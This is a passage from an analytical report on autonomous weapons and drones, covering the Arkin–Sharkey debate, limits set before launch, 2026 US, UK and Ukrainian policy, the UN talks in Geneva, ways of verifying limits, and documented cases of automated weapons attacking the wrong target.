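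Arkin gave six reasons. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching man is armed may shoot because waiting could be fatal, but a machine does not need to protect itself and can hold its fire. It need not have emotions such as fear or anger that distort decisions. It can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into what they already believe. Arkin cited this as a likely factor in the American warship Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. The other reasons are that machines may have better sensors, can combine information from many sources faster, and could record and report violations by the soldiers beside them.

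Arkin cited a 2006 survey by the US Army's Surgeon General of American soldiers and marines in Iraq as evidence of how soldiers behave. About 10% reported mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily, and some 17% agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. The survey also found that 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Respondents with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians. These answers show that anger and loyalty weaken restraint, but they do not measure how often soldiers kill unlawfully.

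The comparison is also less favourable to an autonomous drone than to an autonomous ground robot, because a remote drone operator is not in danger from the person on the screen either and can also wait. Arkin replies that distance brings its own problem, which he calls "numbed killing", and that abuses have occurred with remotely piloted drones too. Part of his argument still holds, since a remote operator can be angry, tired or indifferent.

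Whether a machine would do better depends on two kinds of wrongful attack. If soldiers wrongly attack a share *e* of the people and objects they meet by mistake, and a further share *v* out of fear, anger or revenge, then a machine that makes mistakes at a rate *m* does better only if

*m* < *e* + *v*.

Arkin's argument removes *v*, at least if the people who program and launch the machine do not want revenge. A machine would carry out a commander's order to massacre a village unless somebody had built it to refuse. The argument does not show that *m* is small. Arkin acknowledged this and listed telling combatants from civilians among the remaining "daunting problems".

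### Sharkey's reply

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) focuses his reply on this gap. He argues that a robot lacks three things it would need to tell combatants from civilians. Its sensors may show that something is a person, but little else. Its programmers have no definition of a civilian they could turn into code, because the law defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant and otherwise relies on common sense. The robot also lacks the common sense and battlefield awareness to make up for this.

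Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war. Sharkey objects that the governor cannot identify targets itself and depends on recognition systems that others have yet to build. If the classifier mislabels a wounded man as an armed soldier, the governor will apply the law correctly but to false information. Sharkey also distinguishes between two tasks that militaries call proportionality. Software can already help choose a bomb that will kill fewer people near a target. Deciding whether the target is worth those deaths is harder, and he thinks it requires a responsible human commander.

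Machines have become better at recognising targets since 2012. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone looks for 47 preset categories of military equipment as well as infantry, according to the Financial Times. This improvement weakens Sharkey's point about sensors, but recognising infantry is not enough to tell whether a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. Sparrow adds that a machine hunting armed men must tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and that in many parts of the world carrying a weapon does not make someone a fighter.

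Sparrow also disputes the standard. An army that carelessly kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself because others kill three. Soldiers can choose to obey the law, so he thinks it reasonable to demand that they always do. Arkin would answer that the civilian who survives is better off whatever the standard. Knowing the values of *m*, *e* and *v* would not settle this disagreement.

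The two sides are closer on where such weapons might work. Sparrow accepts that machines can distinguish tanks, warships and aircraft from civilian objects much more reliably than they can distinguish people in a city, and that they might outperform humans in a confined area. Arkin expected machines to surpass soldiers only in narrow situations, and "not soon and not easily". He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. But the survey behind his argument came from Iraq, where soldiers dealt with civilians every day, so it supports replacing human judgement most strongly in settings where machines are worst at recognising targets.

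To know whether removing the operator reduces civilian harm, armies would have to count the civilians harmed by drones with and without operators. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises Britain's defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm.

### Why a hit rate is not an error rate

Supporters also point to accuracy. Chalk writes in *Robotics Age Arrives* that Fedorov has argued AI drones can see their chosen target and so avoid civilian deaths. Drone makers have an interest in making similar claims because they sell the drones, so buyers who are given a hit rate need to know who ran the test, how many drones failed before reaching the target, and what counted as a hit.

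Even an accurate hit rate measures only how often a drone strikes the object it is aimed at. In the Center for Strategic and International Studies' figures for last-mile software, the middle of the range is 15% without the software and 75% with it. At those rates, to hit 15 objects an army needs 100 drones without the software, of which 85 miss, but only 20 with it, of which five miss. If the drones that miss explode near civilians, the software could spare many of those civilians.

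But suppose three of the 15 objects were tractors that somebody had mistaken for tanks. Both groups of drones would have destroyed all three tractors, and the higher hit rate would only mean that the army used fewer drones. With last-mile autonomy, a person still chooses the targets, so the higher hit rate also doesn't show how well software would choose them.

### Governments that moved this way in 2026

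The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 envisaged AI that acts under human monitoring. According to NDTV, it also warned that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It told the military to avoid relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and described serious moral and legal dilemmas without supplying the guidance it said they required. When asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine a possible future. In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons.

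On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He said war was changing faster than the process that supports it and that the military needed "both quality and quantity", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026) reports a request of $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare in 2027, compared with $226 million in 2026.

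The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet, and creating it requires authorisation from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial capability by 1 October. The command's mission is to build and sustain cheap "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers, which includes both remotely piloted drones and those that choose their own targets. The budget therefore shows how much the Pentagon wants drones, but not how many of them would attack without approval. In June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

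British ministers have been more open about the conflict. In May 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". He said Britain's adversaries would not care about having a human in the loop. He insisted that his position was consistent with government policy, which since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets.

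Britain told the United Nations in 2024 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. It defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. Under that definition, a drone that chose its own targets might not count as fully autonomous. The definition does not require a person to approve each attack, and a government could argue that in a jammed area the appropriate involvement ends at launch.

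The UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) commits more than £5 billion to autonomous systems over four years, including £220 million for armed autonomous drones that will fly alongside Apache attack helicopters. It also promises a policy on the responsible use of AI. In August the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). Britain had previously considered existing law on autonomous weapons sufficient, but by December it had joined a UN consensus on preparing a new instrument. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told parliament that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force.

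Ukraine has the most pressing reasons to go further. As defence minister, Fedorov said that the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield", and his ultimate goal was full autonomy. Ukraine's rules still prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack, according to *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). It is unclear how this rule applies to the Octopus, which attacks only drones, but a rule meant to protect people might allow it. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who has confirmed that autonomous drones killed two Russian soldiers in a test near Bakhmut, wants the government to change the rules. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that still needs a person for the last step.

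## The case for limits set before launch

People can decide before launch where a drone may search, for how long, and what it may attack, instead of approving every attack or none. If there is a radio link, somebody also watches the flight and can call off an attack. If jamming cuts the link, the limits still apply because they are part of the drone's program. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) treats limits on autonomy as practical elements of human control.

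Limiting only the area is not enough. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations points out in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) that anti-personnel mines are already autonomous weapons in one sense, since a footstep sets them off. A mine covers a tiny area, but it has no time limit and cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, so it may kill a farmer years after the war ends.

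### The same drone with and without limits

Suppose observers have just seen ten armoured vehicles in a wood. An army sends a single-use drone with the classifier from the earlier example, which matches 90% of real targets and wrongly matches 1.6% of other vehicles. The army allows it to attack only armoured vehicles within ten square kilometres around the wood, for thirty minutes. The area also contains 20 other vehicles, and another drives in every ten minutes, so the drone may pass over 23 other vehicles in that time.

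Without the limits on area and time, the drone could search until its battery or fuel ran out. The researchers Bode and Watts report that loitering munitions built to attack people can fly for between 15 minutes and six hours, with ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. In six hours at 100 kilometres an hour, a drone whose camera covers a strip 500 metres wide would search 300 square kilometres. If traffic is equally dense everywhere, it would pass over about 600 other vehicles.

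The table compares the two drones with a third that stays over the same ten square kilometres for six hours. The traffic figures are invented. The last column assumes that the armoured vehicles have left before the drone arrives and the classifier's errors are independent.

| Limits on area and time | Other vehicles in view | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are false | Chance of a wrong attack if the targets have left |
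|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km², 30 minutes | 23 | 0.4 | 4% | 31% |
| 10 km², six hours | 56 | 0.9 | 9% | 59% |
| None | 600 | 9.6 | 52% | Almost 100% |

The limits help most when the intelligence is out of date. With no armoured vehicles left to find, a drone running a fixed loop goes on checking vehicles until one of them matches by mistake or the search ends. If it checks *n* other vehicles and wrongly matches a share *f* of them, the chance of at least one false match is

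1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

A shorter search over a smaller area reduces *n* but does not make the classifier more accurate. Even the drone with the tightest limits would attack the wrong vehicle almost one time in three.

The limit on target type affects which attacks count as errors. If the users had allowed the drone to attack any vehicle, it would identify most of the cars and lorries it passed as targets, and the software would be working as intended. Many existing weapons have broad target profiles. Of the 24 loitering munitions that Bode and Watts examined, 14 had profiles for attacking people, and 18 were advertised for use in populated areas.

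An army can also undo the benefit of tight limits on each drone by launching more drones. If it sends ten into the same area after the armoured vehicles have left, it should expect about three wrong attacks. It therefore also needs to limit the number of attacks, or check the area again before each launch.

### The Red Cross proposal

The treaty that the ICRC (2026) wants would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. It would also ban unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would:

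- limit the types of target
- limit how long, how widely and on what scale they operate
- allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- require effective human supervision, with the ability to step in and deactivate the weapon in time.

The ICRC compares this to earlier bans on particular weapons, such as certain exploding bullets and lasers designed to blind.

The drone limited to ten square kilometres and thirty minutes would meet some of these conditions, because it attacks vehicles and its area and time are small. But if any of the 20 other vehicles belonged to civilians, the army could not use it there. The proposal would allow such a drone over a stretch of front that civilians have left, but not over a busy road behind the front.

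The requirement for supervision is harder to reconcile with jamming, because nobody can deactivate a drone by radio once the link is lost. If the treaty required supervision throughout the flight, the drone would have to abandon its search when it lost contact, and a jammer could protect a tank just as it can when a person must approve each attack. If the treaty required supervision only while the link worked, the other limits alone would have to prevent harm after it failed.

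What the ban on unpredictable weapons covers would also depend on how states read "sufficiently". Developers cannot fully explain how a large classifier reaches its scores, so under a strict reading the ban could cover most drones that use one. Under a loose reading, it might allow any drone that had done well in tests. Limits on area and time partly address this problem, because they let people predict where and when an attack could happen even if they cannot predict which vehicle the drone will hit.

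The ban on targeting people is simpler. An army could not let a drone attack infantry by itself, although it could still let one attack a tank with soldiers inside. The UN human rights office warned that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain them (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

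### Directive 3000.09

The United States relies on its military's own policy, Directive 3000.09. The policy requires reviews to ensure that a weapon's design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. They can exercise this judgment before launch. Under the January 2023 version, a weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

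The directive also requires realistic testing. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

Both the directive and the ICRC's proposal rely on limits, but the directive sets no maximum area or time. It does not ban weapons that target people, nor does it require civilians to be absent. Officials might therefore reject the drone with no limits for use over a town but accept it over open sea. This flexibility lets officials fit the rules to the weapon and the place, but it also means that outsiders can infer little from the word "appropriate" about what officials would refuse.

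The American government can also change the policy without anyone else's agreement. President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reports that he was directing the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, but by early December it had apparently not published an update, so the public does not know what will change. The definitions could change. Tan (2026) argued in July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that they need updating because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

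Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI weapon or tool. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the group that helps teach staff about the principles, but by February 2026 it had filled only three.

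These principles come from a 2021 memo, not from Directive 3000.09. The ten projects also included tools for surveillance and decision-making, some at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the memo. The survey shows that a military can adopt sensible rules about AI without employing enough people to apply them, but it does not show that officials ignore the directive.

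### Civilians who arrive and targets that leave

Supporters of human approval object that the people who set the limits know only what was in the area at launch. In the example, three vehicles enter the area during the thirty minutes. One might be a bus full of evacuees, which the classifier would have a 1.6% chance of mistaking for an armoured vehicle. The danger is much greater if the bus stops beside a real armoured vehicle. The classifier then correctly identifies the armoured vehicle, and the drone attacks this permitted target within the permitted area and time, killing the bus passengers. An operator who had to approve the attack might have seen the bus.

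Limits on area also depend on the drone having an accurate estimate of its position. If electronic interference shifts that estimate by five kilometres, the permitted area moves by the same distance. The users may have checked the wood and found no civilians, but the drone will search a place they never looked at.

Shorter flights reduce these risks, and a supervisor with a working link can reduce them further. Some places also have few civilians. Limits set before launch therefore work well for interceptor drones such as Ukraine's Octopus, but they work badly over a road that refugees use, even if the flight is short.

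People who would let drones attack freely object that limits cost military effect. A circle of ten square kilometres has a radius of about 1.8 kilometres, so a tank that starts at the centre and drives at 30 kilometres an hour leaves it in less than four minutes. If observers last saw the tank *t* hours ago and it can travel at *v* kilometres an hour in any direction, the area that might contain it is

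π(*vt*)².

After ten minutes this area is about 79 square kilometres, and after twenty minutes about 314. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs more than an hour and a half to travel 100 miles, and by then the target would often have left a small search area around its last sighting.

Tanks cannot drive equally fast in every direction, so the real search area may be smaller. An army can also limit the drone to a few roads or wait for a new sighting. But a strict limit will sometimes let a target escape, and an enemy who knew about the ICRC's rule about civilians could exploit it by keeping tanks near civilian traffic.

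How serious both objections are depends largely on how long ago somebody last looked at the area. Two minutes after a good look, few civilians will have arrived and the tank will still be close, so tight limits protect people without hindering the army much. After two hours, the army must choose between a small area that the target has probably left and a large one that nobody has checked.

### The September text and the October vote

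States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement, and adopted them by consensus on 4 September. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, described them in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text characterises lethal autonomous weapons, confirms that the laws of war apply to them, and requires enough control and human judgement to comply with those laws. It also lists measures to reduce risk and assign responsibility, and requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what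 effects to expect.

Limits set before launch had already come up in these talks. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the experts' 2023 report said that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, included limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks.

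Before the experts adopted the final text, the chair explained on the record how to read its characterisation of autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it "is capable of", not its main purpose. If people order a drone to attack any armoured vehicle in an area, and the drone picks which ones, it counts as autonomous however small the area. The text treats an attack on a "specific group of targets" differently if people have identified the group themselves, for instance a particular formation. An army might therefore argue that a drone sent to attack ten vehicles that people have identified in a wood is not an autonomous weapon. But an ordinary classifier recognises a type of vehicle, so the drone might attack an eleventh that arrived later.

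Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and all mention of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The chair had removed one disputed paragraph the day before. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss of the paragraph, which Austria said had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

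Support for negotiating an agreement had meanwhile grown. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Human Rights Watch counted 76 a year later, 70 of them parties to the convention. In October 2026, according to A News, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The committee decides by majority, so opponents could not block the resolution as they could a decision in Geneva.

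### The November conference in Geneva

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

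Russia had already said in September that existing law fully covers these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war.

Other countries took positions in between. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Guardian, European and NATO states, including Ukraine, supported a new protocol or were open to one, as were China and Iran. The summary lists Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. The legal form a government prefers does not always show how much human control it wants. France, for example, maintains that a person must remain in the decision-making loop.

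*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the bargaining over what was originally a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty. By Friday afternoon, the proposal had become a "framework protocol" that would mainly restate existing law. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates were considering a text that would have them "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

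Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but diplomats quoted in Antena 3's summary said that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks while the American delegates had looked for a compromise.

Under the agreement, experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately. The conference's president said the talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The ICRC makes a similar distinction, but the mandate promises neither prohibitions nor restrictions.

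If these talks fail, supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. Willing countries could then agree on strict limits without Russia's consent. But the treaty would not bind countries that stayed out, and those might include the ones building the most autonomous drones.

### Checking that the limits are real

Any agreement on limits would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles or look for stocks of a banned mine, but they cannot see a drone's limits from the outside. Its permitted area and time may be a few numbers in its memory, which an operator can change in a minute, and its target profile is part of the software. After a strike, the best evidence may therefore be the wreckage, as in Zaporizhzhia.

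Outsiders may be able to establish little about how such a weapon was used, as a dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, shows. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces linked to the Libyan government had used it in 2020 to attack militias without human intervention. Its manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully carries out its missions. Bode and Watts note that STM had earlier advertised it as having "both autonomous and manual modes". They add that much of the public information about such weapons comes from manufacturers, which have a commercial interest in how the weapons are described.

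The September text would make one part of this easier because it covers weapons based on what they can do, so investigators could show that a weapon was covered without proving which mode somebody used. They would still have to prove the mode to show that somebody had broken a limit.

A tamper-proof log could help investigators establish what limits were set before a launch and who set them. Before launch, the ground station would record the software version, the target profile, the permitted area and time, and the name of the person who set them. It would then calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the record, and send the fingerprint to an outside body. The military could keep the record itself secret unless a strike was disputed. Investigators would then ask for the record and check it against the fingerprint.

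Such a log suits limits set before launch because it records the important decisions before the drone takes off. The record would survive if the drone destroyed itself or lost its link. But it would show only which settings somebody had entered in the ground station. Proving that the drone used those settings would require its computer to refuse any software or settings missing from the log, and inspectors to check that it did. A government could also launch drones without a log, or refuse to hand over the records.

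Inspectors could instead watch the tests. They could fly the drone over tanks, lorries and tractors to measure how often it matches each one. They could put a tank just outside the permitted area to see whether the drone ignores it, and let the time limit expire while another is in view. They would not need to read the software, which matters because Turkey, in accepting the September text, insisted that nothing in it requires states to share source code or training data.

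Ruling out rare errors in this way would take many tests. If a drone passes over *n* different vehicles without a false match, inspectors can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 vehicles, and the result would apply only to conditions like those in the test. Whenever developers retrained the classifier, inspectors would have to repeat the tests and compare the fingerprint of the version they tested with the one in the launch record.

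Armies could adopt some of these measures without waiting for a treaty. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in a briefing listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), describes procurement as the stage when militaries specify how people and machines will interact and carry out legal reviews. A defence ministry could refuse to buy drones that keep no log. It could also ask for physical limits that an inspector can check without seeing any software, such as a battery that lasts only thirty minutes. A small battery would limit how long and how far the drone could fly, but the inspector would still have to test the software to learn what it attacks.

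## How automated weapons have attacked the wrong target

How much control people need over an autonomous drone depends partly on how often it attacks the wrong target. The public evidence comes from a few well-known cases. A Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, but probably not because its software mistook them for a target. A Ukrainian test near Bakhmut and a Turkish drone in Libya may have been early examples of autonomous killing, but neither is a known accident. An anti-aircraft gun in South Africa accidentally killed nine soldiers, apparently because a part failed.

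### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia without transmitting radio signals. According to Hindustan Times, operators had launched them towards the station, 14 kilometres from the front line, and left the software to select targets there, most likely propane tanks. One drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people taking shelter. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries. According to Outlook India, Ukraine's state news agency had at first reported two dead and nine injured.

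In the final seconds the software had to choose an object and steer the drone into it. The published findings suggest that the steering failed. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station. The findings contain no evidence that it mistook another object for a propane tank.

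Even if an operator had approved the propane tank as the target, the drone might have hit the same wall if the software was still steering. An operator with a live picture and working controls might have flown round the building, or called off the attack on seeing people there. But hitting the tank would not necessarily have been safer, because the explosion could have killed more people than the drone did. Much of the danger came from people's decision, before launch, to attack a petrol station in a city.

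The New York Times published the findings on 24 August, after speaking to Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises the investigation, lists their reasons for thinking that the drones chose their own targets. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also contained minicomputers, whose unencrypted memory held images of the terrain and code showing what the drones had been trained to attack.

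Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna is weak evidence by itself that a drone chose its own target, because the drone could have been following a pre-programmed route. The code for recognising propane tanks is better evidence, since a drone that only flies to fixed coordinates does not need it. However, the two drones the reporters saw had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article, and Russia has not publicly confirmed that its drones choose targets autonomously.

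There is therefore good evidence that Russia was flying drones over Zaporizhzhia that were built to pick their own targets. The claim that this drone had picked a propane tank before it hit the wall is an inference from what investigators know about drones of the same kind.

### The test near Bakhmut

The Ukrainian test took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, but became public only in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker who wants Ukraine to relax its rules, described it to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), ten quadcopters flew to the front in what he called "Terminator Mode", with no link to an operator and no video feed. Piloted drones later flew over the area and found what he described as "a couple of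 soldiers, one truck".

Nobody watched the attacks, so the result is inferred from what the piloted drones found. Artillery or another drone unit could also have killed the two soldiers and wrecked the truck near the front, unless somebody had filmed the area just before the test. If each of the ten drones could attack only once, no more than three were needed to cause the damage. The other seven or more may have crashed, found nothing, or hit something that the piloted drones did not see.

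The only named source for the test is the man whose company made the drones, who has a commercial interest in showing that they work. Niles reports in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that the company has not repeated the test and that military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions about it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to.

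Even if the account is accurate, it cannot show how often the drones make mistakes. Kokhanovskyy said of the drone that "everything it sees will be killed". If its users treat everything in an area as a target, they will not record any attack there as an error. By his description, the drone would also have targeted a Ukrainian patrol that strayed into the area, or a wounded Russian who could no longer fight.

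### Libya and the Kargu-2

In March 2020, Libya's UN-backed government began an offensive against the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged". It attributed the attacks to combat drones or to autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. The panel said users had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

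The panel's wording leaves open whether a machine hunted people by itself, although many news reports presented the incident as the first time one had. Because the panel wrote "or", the passage does not establish which weapon attacked whom. Even a weapon that can operate without a link to its operator may have had one at the time. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) observed that the panel also did not say whether a Kargu-2 had killed anyone.

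The panel's report says that Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems "suffered significant casualties", but an article in The Verge, reprinted by Rešlová in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, applied those words to his forces instead. The date of the attack is also uncertain. News reports placed it in March, when the offensive began, but the panel's list of embargo violations gives 27 May as the day the panel identified the Kargu-2.

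The drone's maker, STM, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously. According to The EurAsian Times (2021), STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, said an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike. He said the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell people, animals and vehicles apart. Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times and had found their own way to the target area, but that operators on the ground had decided when to strike.

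STM and the Turkish military both had reasons to deny an autonomous attack, so their statements are not conclusive. The panel was also poorly placed to know whether the drones had acted autonomously. Theatrum Belli, a French military affairs site, points out that the experts had collected most of their evidence from a distance because of the war and the pandemic. Without a record of the drones' radio signals, it is hard to see how the panel could have established that no operator was in contact with them.

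Even if the Kargu-2 did attack by itself, the attack was not necessarily a mistake. Retreating soldiers who have not surrendered are generally still lawful targets. The case is evidence that autonomous attacks on people may have begun by 2020, but it doesn't show how often they go wrong.

### The South African gun

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon GDF-005 anti-aircraft gun jammed during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, then began firing out of control. It killed nine soldiers and wounded 14. The computerised gun can aim at aircraft using radar data. Each of its two barrels fires about 550 shells a minute, so the gun can fire about 18 a second, and the soldiers nearby had almost no time to stop it.

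Soon after the accident, an army spokesman said he assumed a mechanical problem had caused it, while some news reports suggested a computer error. Richard Young, an engineer who ran a defence company, told the South African news site ITWeb that he could not believe the fault was purely mechanical. He said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials in the 1990s. A military inquiry later blamed a mechanical failure.

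There is no good evidence that the gun selected the soldiers as targets, although writers often list the accident among those caused by killer robots. The accident is more useful as an example of what Scharre calls damage potential. People were standing beside the gun, but it fired faster than they could react.

### Four kinds of failure

Automated weapons attack the wrong target mainly because they misclassify it, their surroundings change, their software or mechanical parts fail, or an enemy deceives them. A better classifier would not have prevented every accident described here.

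In a wrong classification, the software misidentifies an object, as the American Patriot system did with friendly aircraft. This is more likely when the pictures differ from the training examples. In December 2021, Defense One reported on an experimental American target-recognition system that had worked well when looking for a single missile from an oblique angle. When it was given pictures of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time. Daniel Simpson, the Air Force general who described the test, said the system had estimated its own accuracy at 90%.

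In 2019, researchers found a similar weakness in image classifiers when they built ObjectNet, a test of about 50,000 pictures of household objects photographed from unusual angles and in unusual places. Leading classifiers of the time performed 40 to 45% worse on it than on the standard test. Newer classifiers have narrowed this gap, but a drone also has to identify targets through smoke, snow and camouflage, and recognise vehicles that are already damaged.

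A modest decline in accuracy can matter a great deal when targets are rare. The classifier in the earlier example matched 90% of tanks and 1.6% of other vehicles. Suppose snow halves the share of tanks it matches to 45% and doubles the share of other vehicles to 3.2%. Among 100 tanks and 9,900 other vehicles, the drone would then match 45 tanks and about 317 other vehicles. The share of matches that are false would rise from 64% to 88%.

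The type of sensor also affects which mistakes are possible. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher quoted in The Verge's article, said that a weapon that homes in on radar signals will not attack a child in the street, because children do not emit radar signals. A classifier that uses camera images might mistake the child for a soldier. Kallenborn cited a study in which changing a single pixel made such software reach a completely different conclusion. He said in 2021 that it was an open question how often this happens in real use.

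An attack can be wrong even when the classifier identifies the target correctly, because the surroundings can change, as when the bus described earlier stops beside an armoured vehicle. The attack can also cause the change, because people who hear drones coming run for cover. A drone travelling at 100 kilometres an hour takes more than eight minutes to fly the 14 kilometres from the front line to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. In that time, people can gather beside a wall that had nobody near it when the drone took off.

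Software and mechanical faults can send a weapon in the wrong direction regardless of what its classifier has recognised. Such faults probably explain the South African gun accident and the drones that flew off after losing contact with their operators. They may also explain the miss at Zaporizhzhia, if the steering software could not cope with the building, but wind, damage or interference could have caused it instead. Requiring an operator's approval before each attack does little against a fault that occurs after approval or makes a weapon fire without a command.

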